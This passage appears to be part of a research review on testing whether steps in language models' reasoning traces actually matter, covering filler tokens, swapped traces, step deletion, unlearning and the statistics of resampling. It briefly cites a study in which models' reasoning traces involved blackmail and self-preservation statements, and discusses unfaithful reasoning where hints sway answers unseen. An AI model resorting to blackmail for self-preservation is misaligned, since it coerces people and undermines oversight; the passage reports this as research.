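When Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with dots in 2023, accuracy did not improve. Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn to use dots by training small four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of groups of digits, and the model must decide whether any three groups add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

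This task suits parallel computation. A list of 12 groups has 66 pairs. The model can add one pair at each dot, use the next layer to check whether a third group completes the sum, and then, at the answer position, look for a match.

On lists of 12, models with dots were right 100 per cent of the time. Models without dots were right 66 per cent of the time, which was close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six, the models could learn the task without dots.

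To test whether the model used the dots for computation, the researchers froze all of a trained model except its final attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with about 60 per cent of the dots. On an easier version of the task, which a model could solve without dots, 2 per cent of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

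In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the input disguised the digits and gave the key only at the end. Accuracy was 78.7 per cent without intermediate text, 93.6 per cent with filler and 95.1 per cent with a written trace. But the filler repeated the disguised input with dots in between, so the model may have benefited from reading the input again after it had the key.

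The models learned to use dots only with special training data, in which half of the 3SUM examples had dots and the other half had written traces listing the sum of every pair. When trained on dots alone, they stayed at about 71 per cent accuracy on lists of 14, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written traces in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as in most human reasoning. Eight of nine such runs failed to make use of the dots, and the ninth still reached 93 per cent with only a tenth of them. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that this was not a basic limitation of transformers.

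### Filler in current models

Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer and did not let the models write out any reasoning. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
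| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Several unknowns, each defined by another | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler before the question did not help. This fits the explanation above, because a position can use only the text that precedes it.

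The largest gains came on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. These gains are compatible with the limit on dots because the chains were short enough to fit within the model's layers. Brauer and colleagues decoded the model's activations and found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with and without filler, but with filler they were spread over many positions.

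They also tested whether the answer depended on what the model had calculated at the dots. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's stored results at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The model then gave the first question's answer in 13 per cent of cases. That answer's rank among the possible next tokens rose from about 96th to 11th. This shows that the dots held information about a particular question, whereas a single deletion test would have shown only that they mattered.

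The benefit varied widely in other experiments. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models ten worked examples and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 72 to 82 per cent on multiplying four-digit numbers and from 46 to 57 per cent on nested arithmetic. Qwen3-235B became slightly worse on both. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. This model wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of its outputs despite efforts to prevent it. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the remaining problems may have been easier.

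A gain from filler does not prove that the model works on the question at the filler positions. On multiplication without worked examples, filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from reading the question or anything else before them, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent, so calculations about the question at those positions can't explain the gain. The gain also persisted in a second set of runs with a lower baseline of about 42 per cent. The researchers suggest that the additional positions may change how the model distributes its attention.

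Filler can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Qwen3.5-397B solved 91 per cent of the multiplication problems without filler, but almost none after a list of animals, fruits or colours, when it produced long outputs instead of short answers. If a model fails when filler replaces a reasoning step, the filler may have caused the failure, so the result doesn't show that the model needed the original content. Trying several kinds of filler helps to detect this problem.

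The evidence on broader sets of problems is mixed. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that filler had practically no overall effect on frontier models, while repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, generally larger for smaller models. But more than 64 padding tokens, which normally fill unused space in a model's input, severely reduced accuracy in most of the models tested.

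When filler helps, it shows that a model can use positions without relevant content, but not that the model uses the words of its own reasoning traces this way. Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains are small compared with those from written reasoning, so lost positions alone are unlikely to explain a large drop in performance after deletion.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

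Another way to separate the effect of a trace's content from its other effects is to train a model on traces unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues did this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a path from start to goal. One model learned to write only the path. A second also learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells the algorithm considers and visits. A third trained on the same data with the traces shuffled, so each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

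They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on 50,000 mazes in the same three ways. The table shows how often each model found a valid path. All training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, but the last two types of test maze can contain loops.

| Test mazes | Small model: path only | Small model: correct traces | Small model: swapped traces | Qwen3-8B: path only | Qwen3-8B: correct traces | Qwen3-8B: swapped traces |
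|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

For the small models, swapped traces were about as useful as correct ones. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it solved 83 per cent of the Wilson mazes. When the researchers trained small models on Searchformer mazes instead, swapped traces were clearly better. On mazes of that type, training on swapped traces gave 89 per cent correct paths, compared with 56 per cent for correct traces.

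Swapping only some of the traces worked less well. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy on Wilson mazes was 60 per cent when three quarters of the traces were swapped, but it recovered when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct. One possible reason is that a model trained on a mixture has to learn both to use its trace and to ignore it.

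These results do not show how irrelevant traces help. The traces may give the model more token positions in which to compute while it solves a maze. Or they may help only during training, by giving the model many more tokens from which to learn general facts about mazes, such as which cells are next to each other. In that case they would resemble introns that help evolution but do nothing in the finished program. One could test this by deleting the trace from the trained model's output, or replacing it with dots, and then having the model produce the path. The published experiments only compare models that were trained differently.

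The results for Qwen3-8B also count against a general conclusion. Training on swapped traces greatly improved on the original model's 1.3 per cent on Wilson mazes, but training on paths alone improved it just as much. Valmeekam and colleagues cite the improvement from swapped traces when they describe the results as largely consistent with those for the small models. However, swapped traces made Qwen3-8B worse than training on paths alone did on every maze type except Searchformer, where it solved almost nothing either way. Correct traces raised its accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78 to 99 per cent, so their content probably helped there.

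For models that did not train on swapped traces, the study therefore shows only that better accuracy after training on traces does not prove that a model uses their content, because irrelevant traces can sometimes produce the same improvement. The study does not show that ordinary reasoning models ignore what they write. Even the small model trained on correct traces may have used them, since about 98 per cent of its correct paths on Wilson mazes came with a fully valid trace. Giving that model a trace from another maze would test this directly.

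### Deleting valid steps or merging them

Baherwani and colleagues describe a passage whose content did not matter, although deleting it lowered accuracy. They gave Qwen3-235B two arithmetic problems at once and trained it to write a trace for each. The reward depended on the second answer, with a penalty if the first trace contained anything relevant to the second problem. The model learned to write a nearly empty first trace and answered 96.5 per cent of the second problems correctly. Accuracy fell to 94.4 per cent without the first trace, but putting a single random token in its place restored accuracy. One token allows little computation, so the model probably needed only a sign that the first trace had ended and the second could begin.

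Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary reasoning. They first added five kinds of valid but inefficient step to solutions of GSM8K problems. For a step that calculates 10 × 8 = 80, these were:

1. an exact repetition,
2. a paraphrase,
3. a series of smaller steps that name the numbers and the operation before multiplying,
4. a circular check that divides 80 by 10 and multiplies again,
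5. a true but irrelevant remark about the people in the problem.

Models that grade reasoning steps often accepted these additions because they were correct. One 72-billion-parameter model kept 84 per cent of the exact repetitions. Lee and Yu's method instead uses four measures based on two small language models.

| Measure | Flags a step if | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous step | It is above 0.85 | Delete |
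| Similarity to the question | It is below 0.25 | Delete |
| Information density: log(perplexity) / length | It is below 0.1 | Merge |
| Progress: 1 − similarity of the text before and after adding the step | It is below 0.03 × 0.95^t for step t | Merge |

The method kept none of the repetitions, 2 per cent of the paraphrases and circular checks, and 16 to 20 per cent of the other two types. But it kept only about half of the original steps unchanged and marked nearly all the others for merging.

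Neither of the last two measures directly tests whether a step is necessary. Perplexity is already an average per token, so dividing it by length again gives long steps a low density even if they are informative. Progress tends to shrink as the text gets longer, because one more step changes a long text less than a short one. The falling threshold only roughly corrects for this.

Lee and Yu then applied these rules to traces that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for GSM8K problems. They removed the marked final answer and had the model answer from what was left. The deletion rules in the table appear to be cumulative.

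| Treatment | Steps removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 0% | 82.03% |
| Delete steps similar to the previous one | 15% | 84.46% |
| Also delete irrelevant steps | 17% | 84.38% |
| Also delete low-density steps | 22% | 84.53% |
| Also delete low-progress steps | 73% | 76.65% |
| Merge steps without restrictions | 70% | 76.95% |
| Merge steps with restrictions | 54% | 81.12% |
| Delete steps at random | 30% | 76.88% |
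| Delete steps at random | 50% | 66.72% |

Deleting low-progress steps thus left accuracy 5.38 percentage points below that of the original traces. The percentages are consistent with GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems, where the difference would be 71 problems. The drop is nearly 8 points from the row just above, where the other deletions had already raised accuracy.

Deleting low-progress steps still did less damage than deleting the same number at random. Deleting 73 per cent of steps by these rules did about as much damage as deleting 30 per cent at random. Lee and Yu infer that many low-progress steps are "connective tissue", which the model needs even though they add little that is new.

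Merging recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only with two restrictions. A language model rewrote a flagged step together with the preceding text only if the two were similar enough and the preceding text was not already too dense. Otherwise, the step started a new passage. Merging without these restrictions recovered only 0.3 points. With them, accuracy came within 0.91 points of the original, but the traces also kept 46 per cent of their steps instead of 27 per cent, so some of the recovery may come from removing fewer steps.

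Lee and Yu report that deleting 73 per cent of the steps shortened the text by only 11 per cent, whereas deleting 22 per cent had shortened it by 20 per cent. They don't explain the difference. If these lengths include what the model wrote when it answered, the model may have regenerated some of the missing reasoning, so the deletion would have removed less than it seems.

The experiment also can't show whether a merged step helps by connecting the surrounding text or by supplying information, because merging preserves both the link and the step's numbers and facts. To test this, one could replace the low-progress steps with neutral phrases that contain no numbers or facts from the problem. If accuracy recovered, the deleted steps would have served mainly as connections; otherwise, the model had probably been using their content.

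## How often do these tests give the wrong verdict?

A test for idle segments can wrongly classify a working segment as idle (a false idle verdict) or an idle segment as necessary (a false necessary verdict).

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the question the test is meant to answer. A verdict that "12 times 7 is 84" is idle can be right about the sentence's direct effect but wrong if we take it to mean that the model never needed the multiplication. Even when a test on a trace fits the question, it can give a wrong verdict because it relies on a limited number of sampled answers.

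The table lists the main causes of both errors, with a control for each.

| Cause | False verdict | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Another segment supplies the same result | Idle | Delete both, then put one back |
| The answer appears elsewhere in the trace | Idle | Remove stated answers first |
| The model writes the deleted content again | Idle | Resample until the content stays out |
| The model ignores an off-policy edit | Idle | Use replacements sampled from the model |
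| Many segments each contribute a little | Idle | Add or remove them in groups |
| An early forced answer is right by luck | Idle, for later steps | Require later forced answers to be right too |
| The fitness cases never make the instruction matter | Idle | Test on new inputs |
| Errors on different cases offset each other | Idle | Compare outputs case by case |
| The model can answer without a trace | Necessary, for the first step | Test the empty trace |
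| Two segments cancel each other | Necessary | Delete both |
| A deletion exposes a value from a structural intron | Necessary | Remove structural introns first |
| An inserted mistake misleads the model | Necessary | Compare with plain deletion |
| The edit breaks the output format | Necessary | Inspect the outputs and try other edits |
| Discarding rollouts in which the content returns leaves mostly failures | Necessary | Intervene again at each return |
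| The divergence between two samples is biased upwards | Necessary | Shuffle rollouts between the two sets |
| The experimenter tests many segments | Necessary | Use a stricter threshold |
| There are too few answers or rollouts | Either | Repeat with more, using fresh samples |

Comparing a shortened trace with a simpler baseline can reveal that the cut broke the output format. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a model that reasons in fixed steps about documents that may contradict what it has learned. Accuracy was 78.1 per cent with the full trace and 32.6 per cent when the researchers cut it after the second step, which is below the average of 44.7 per cent without any documents. The researchers suggest that the cut left the model partway through a fixed output format, so it couldn't reach the marker for its final answer. Misleading documents in the prompt may also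 have contributed. Either way, the drop doesn't measure only the value of the missing steps.

### Five answers per deletion

Nikankin and colleagues accept a deletion if at least four of five sampled answers are right. If deleting a step really lowers the success rate to 60 per cent, the chance of passing is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34.

If each harmful deletion has a 34 per cent chance of passing, a search that tries ten of them, with independent answers each time, will accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98 per cent. Their search also retries steps it has kept, which gives a harmful deletion more chances to pass.

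Sampling more answers per deletion reduces this risk. The table shows how often a deletion passes when at least 80 per cent of the answers must be right, regardless of how many are sampled.

| True success rate after deletion | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

If ten deletions each lower success to 60 per cent, the chance of accepting at least one of them is about 41 per cent with 20 answers and about 2 per cent with 50.

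One false idle verdict can lead to false necessary verdicts later in the search. Once a harmful deletion has lowered the success rate to 60 per cent, deleting a completely idle step also passes the test only 34 per cent of the time. The search may then stop with idle steps still in the core.

The same noise affects the choice of problems. Nikankin and colleagues keep a problem if the model fails at least four of five attempts without a reasoning trace. A problem that the model solves 40 per cent of the time without one therefore has a 34 per cent chance of being kept.

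How often these tests give the wrong verdict in practice depends on how many deletions lead to intermediate success rates. Five answers are enough if the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. One can check this by retesting the final core with fresh answers. The answers from the search are too favourable, because the search keeps only traces that have just passed.

### A hundred rollouts per sentence

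Resampling compares two proportions, such as the share of right answers with and without a sentence. If the true shares are p and p′ and the sets contain n and m rollouts, the standard error of the difference is

√[p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/m].

With 100 rollouts on each side and a success rate near one half, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 7 percentage points. A sentence with no effect will therefore show a difference of more than 14 points about 5 per cent of the time. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 5,000 rollouts on each side.

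The standard error is larger for counterfactual importance, which uses only rollouts whose replacement sentence differs from the original. With ten such rollouts, it is about 17 percentage points, which explains why Bogdan and colleagues warn about sentences with fewer than ten.

A divergence has an additional problem because it can't be negative. Two sets of rollouts from the same distribution will differ a little by chance, and every such difference raises the estimate. If there are k possible answers, the average estimate when the true divergence is zero is roughly

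(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m).

With 100 rollouts on each side, this is 0.01 for two answers and 0.05 for six. With 100 on one side and ten on the other, it is 0.06 for two answers and 0.28 for six. Sentences with few different replacements therefore tend to look more important. The formula is only approximate when some answers are rare. If an answer occurs only in the rollouts without the sentence, the estimate is infinite unless the researcher adjusts the counts.

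One control is to shuffle the rollouts between the two sets, as Rockett did with the errors of pruned trees, and recompute the divergence. The original divergence is evidence of an effect only if it is well above the shuffled values.

The bias does not undermine Macar and colleagues' finding that statements about self-preservation hardly affect blackmail, because an upward bias can't explain a low value. Their divergences of 0.001 to 0.003 are smaller than the bias expected from a simple count of 100 rollouts on each side, unless nearly all the rollouts ended the same way. The researchers may have adjusted the counts.

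Testing every sentence in a trace raises the chance of at least one false alarm. In a trace of 100 idle sentences with a success rate near one half, about five will show a difference of more than 14 points, and the largest difference will typically be around 19 points. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent would require a threshold of about 25 points.

Neighbouring sentences share a set of rollouts. If that set contains too many right answers by chance, the success rate appears to rise at the first sentence and fall at the second. A jump that disappears after one sentence is therefore more likely to be noise than one that lasts.

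False alarms matter most when few sentences have an effect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sentences matter, and that a test finds 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the idle ones. It will flag 18 sentences that matter and 49 that are idle, so 73 per cent of its "necessary" verdicts are false. Only two of its 933 "idle" verdicts are false. Du and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of steps or fewer were consequential, so a list of "important" sentences needs more checking than an estimate of how many are idle.

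### Planting segments of known status

Researchers can measure a test's error rate by planting segments whose status they already know. In a program, they can insert lines such as `r0 := r0 * 1`, or empty instructions like Brameier's explicit introns, and count how many the test finds. To get lines known to be essential, they can start from a program that fails if any single instruction is removed. The hit rate depends on what they plant. For example, data-flow tracing finds every structural intron but no semantic ones.

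Planting non-functional sentences in a reasoning trace is harder, because a model may react to a remark the experimenter considers irrelevant. Lee and Yu planted inefficient steps, but their results apply to a method based on similarity and perplexity, not to deletion or resampling.

Essential sentences are easier to plant, for example by leaving a price out of the question and stating it only in the trace. Without that sentence, the model can only guess. Stating the price twice would create overdetermination, which a leave-one-out test should miss and joint deletion should find. A test that found all 50 planted sentences could still have a true miss rate as high as about 6 per cent.

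No such study, with hit rates for deletion and resampling, seems to exist yet for reasoning traces. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) is the closest equivalent, but it plants knowledge in the model instead. It edits two copies of a model so that one treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other London. Both copies should answer "No" to the same question, one "because Berlin is the capital of France" and the other "because London is the capital of France". If the edit worked, each explanation should be faithful for one copy and unfaithful for the other, and a good measure of faithfulness should tell the two cases apart.

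These tests have done poorly when checked. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) cites two such studies. In a causal evaluation by Zaman and Srivastava, prominent measures often failed to beat random baselines. In a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, measures based on altering the trace did worse than chance on examples of known status.

### Comparing scores with human labels

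Angdembay and colleagues compared a deletion score with human judgements from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The score is the average change in the probability of the model's answer when one step is missing:

(1/T) × Σ |P(answer | full trace) − P(answer | trace without step i)|,

where T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace.

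The comparison covered 633 traces from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A faithful trace should usually score higher than an unfaithful one, but it did so in only about 35 per cent of random pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Among traces with correct answers, the figure was 33 per cent.

| Trace | Average score |
|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful | 0.230 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 0.405 |
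| Wrong answer, faithful | 0.371 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 0.397 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. One that has instead justified an answer it can't derive may depend more on the text. If so, deletion wrongly marks steps as idle mainly where the reasoning is sound.

Human labels can also be wrong, because readers see only the text, not what the model computed. The researchers found the same reversal in traces where a hint had apparently changed the model's answer without appearing in the trace. The labels for these traces come from an experiment rather than a reader's impression, but they can still be wrong because a single sampled answer can change by chance.

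GPT-4o mini, which read each trace and rated its faithfulness, agreed with the human labels much better, ranking 78 per cent of pairs correctly over all 1,303 labelled traces. This does not prove that it detects causes better, since it judged the same text as the human readers and may have responded to the same features.

### Removing a step from the model's weights

A model may fill in a deleted step from what it learned in training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the step's content from the model itself.

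1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a trace, and keep the question only if both answers agree.
2. Take one sentence of the trace and train the model to make its content words less probable, while limiting changes to its predictions on four other steps.
3. Ask the altered model the question again, without a trace.
4. Count the step as faithful if the answer changes.
5. Return to the original model and repeat this for every other sentence.

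The study tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Training reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19 to 72 per cent on average, while accuracy on general exam questions hardly changed.

Unlearning a reasoning step changed the model's answer to the question the step came from in 8 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. As a control, the researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and only 0.5 to 5 per cent of those answers changed. For every model and set of questions, the answer to the step's own question changed at least three times as often as the control answers. But the control figures are averages over all five rounds of training, so they may understate the side effects after the last round.

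The researchers also compared unlearning with inserting a mistake into the trace. In 12 of 16 comparisons, unlearning changed the answer in more traces, by a margin of more than one percentage point. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, unlearning changed the answer in 40 per cent of traces and an inserted mistake did so in 16 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that editing the text underestimates faithfulness. But they report only the totals for each test, so the traces where a mistake changed the answer could all be among those where unlearning did, or none of them could be.

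The two tests also measure different things. Unlearning can show that the knowledge expressed in a sentence matters, but not that writing the sentence had any effect, because the altered model answers without a trace. For example, the model may need to know that iron is magnetic, even if it would have used that fact without writing "Iron is magnetic."

Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between how strongly they unlearned a step and how often the answer changed, which they interpret as evidence that the traces are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also changed more unrelated answers. At the strongest setting for Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge, 97 per cent of traces contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer, but 41 per cent of the answers to other questions also changed. General damage to the model could therefore produce much of the correlation.

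They describe their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. Unlearning may fail to remove the content, or the model may have several ways to reach the answer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a step is non-functional. Volunteers' ratings of how well 100 steps supported the answer also correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning.

### True and decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, propose a score that is meant to detect steps whose content appears twice. They change the numbers in a step by 1 to 3 and force an answer immediately after it. They do this once with the preceding text intact and once with its numbers changed too. Let c be the preceding text, s the step, and c′ and s′ their altered versions. If A is the answer the model gives after its full trace, the two effects are

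N = P(A | q, c, s) − P(A | q, c, s′),

S = P(A | q, c′, s) − P(A | q, c′, s′).

N measures whether the step is necessary when the earlier text is intact, and S measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. The true-thinking score is (|N| + |S|)/2.

Suppose a trace contains "12 times 7 is 84" and then "Check: 7 times 12 is 84". Altering the check lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.96 to 0.94 when the first sentence is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.10 when the first sentence is altered. The check's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.50)/2 = 0.26. Judged by N alone, the check would seem to do almost nothing. Mueller recommends the same kind of two-way test for network components.

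Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On MATH problems, steps with a score of at most 0.005 made up nearly 60 per cent of the trace for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The score uses the model's probabilities directly, so the sampling noise described above does not affect these figures.

The results can still include many false idle verdicts. The model has to answer immediately after the step, when it may not yet have enough information to solve the problem. For 12 × 7 + 9 × 8, a model that has written only "12 times 7 is 84" may be unlikely to answer 156 whether the sentence contains 84 or 86. The sentence then scores close to zero, even if the model needs the 84 later. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to have higher scores, as one would expect from this problem.

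Altering only numbers can also leave the answer in place. In one example of a decorative check, the text before the check already ends with the answer, "cot x", which has no numbers to alter. The check therefore appears to contribute nothing, whether or not the numbers in that text are altered.

### Do different tests agree?

Zhao and colleagues report that N and S often differ for the same step, so the share of steps counted as idle depends on whether a test uses N, S or both. The full score partly agrees with joint deletion. For Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But high-scoring steps tend to come late, when the trace may already state the answer. A useful comparison would keep the same number of steps from the end of the trace, regardless of score.

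They also compared the true-thinking score with one based on deleting the step. For each score, they calculated the average difference between the model's activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added this difference to the activations at a step with altered numbers, which the model had previously ignored, to see whether the model would now follow the error. With the true-thinking score, this changed 50 per cent of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH, compared with 2.5 per cent for the deletion score and 2 per cent for a random change. The advantage was much smaller for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the figures were 14, 11 and 5 per cent. Each figure comes from the layer that worked best for that method, so the results are better evidence that the scores select different steps than of which score is right.

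Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with the model's attention. Some attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text, concentrate on a few sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences under resampling, but the rank correlation was only 0.22, about as low as the correlation they found when they blocked attention to a sentence. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives, which may account for part of the relationship.

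Noise in resampling limits how strongly its results can correlate with those of another method. If two resampling runs on the same trace had a correlation of only 0.5, another method would be unlikely to match either run closely. Repeating the resampling would show how much of the disagreement between methods comes from chance.

A low correlation can also come from the way researchers record the result. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares two ways of measuring the same edit: whether the answer changes, and how much its probability changes. The rank correlation between them was 0.79 for early answering but only 0.48 for added mistakes. This looks like substantial disagreement, but a yes-or-no result creates many tied ranks. If a share r of the answers change, the highest possible rank correlation is

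√[3r(1 − r)].

If 9 per cent of answers change, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.50, even if those answers have the largest changes in probability. The ordinary correlation between the two measures was 0.93 for added mistakes and 0.91 for early answering, so the measures agree much better than the rank correlations suggest.

Faithfulness measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares several measures' rankings of two models with how often each model openly states in its traces what influenced its answers. Measures based on entropy and gradients gave the order expected from those rates, while a measure of necessity based on blocking attention reversed it. With only two models, however, a random ranking would be right half the time.
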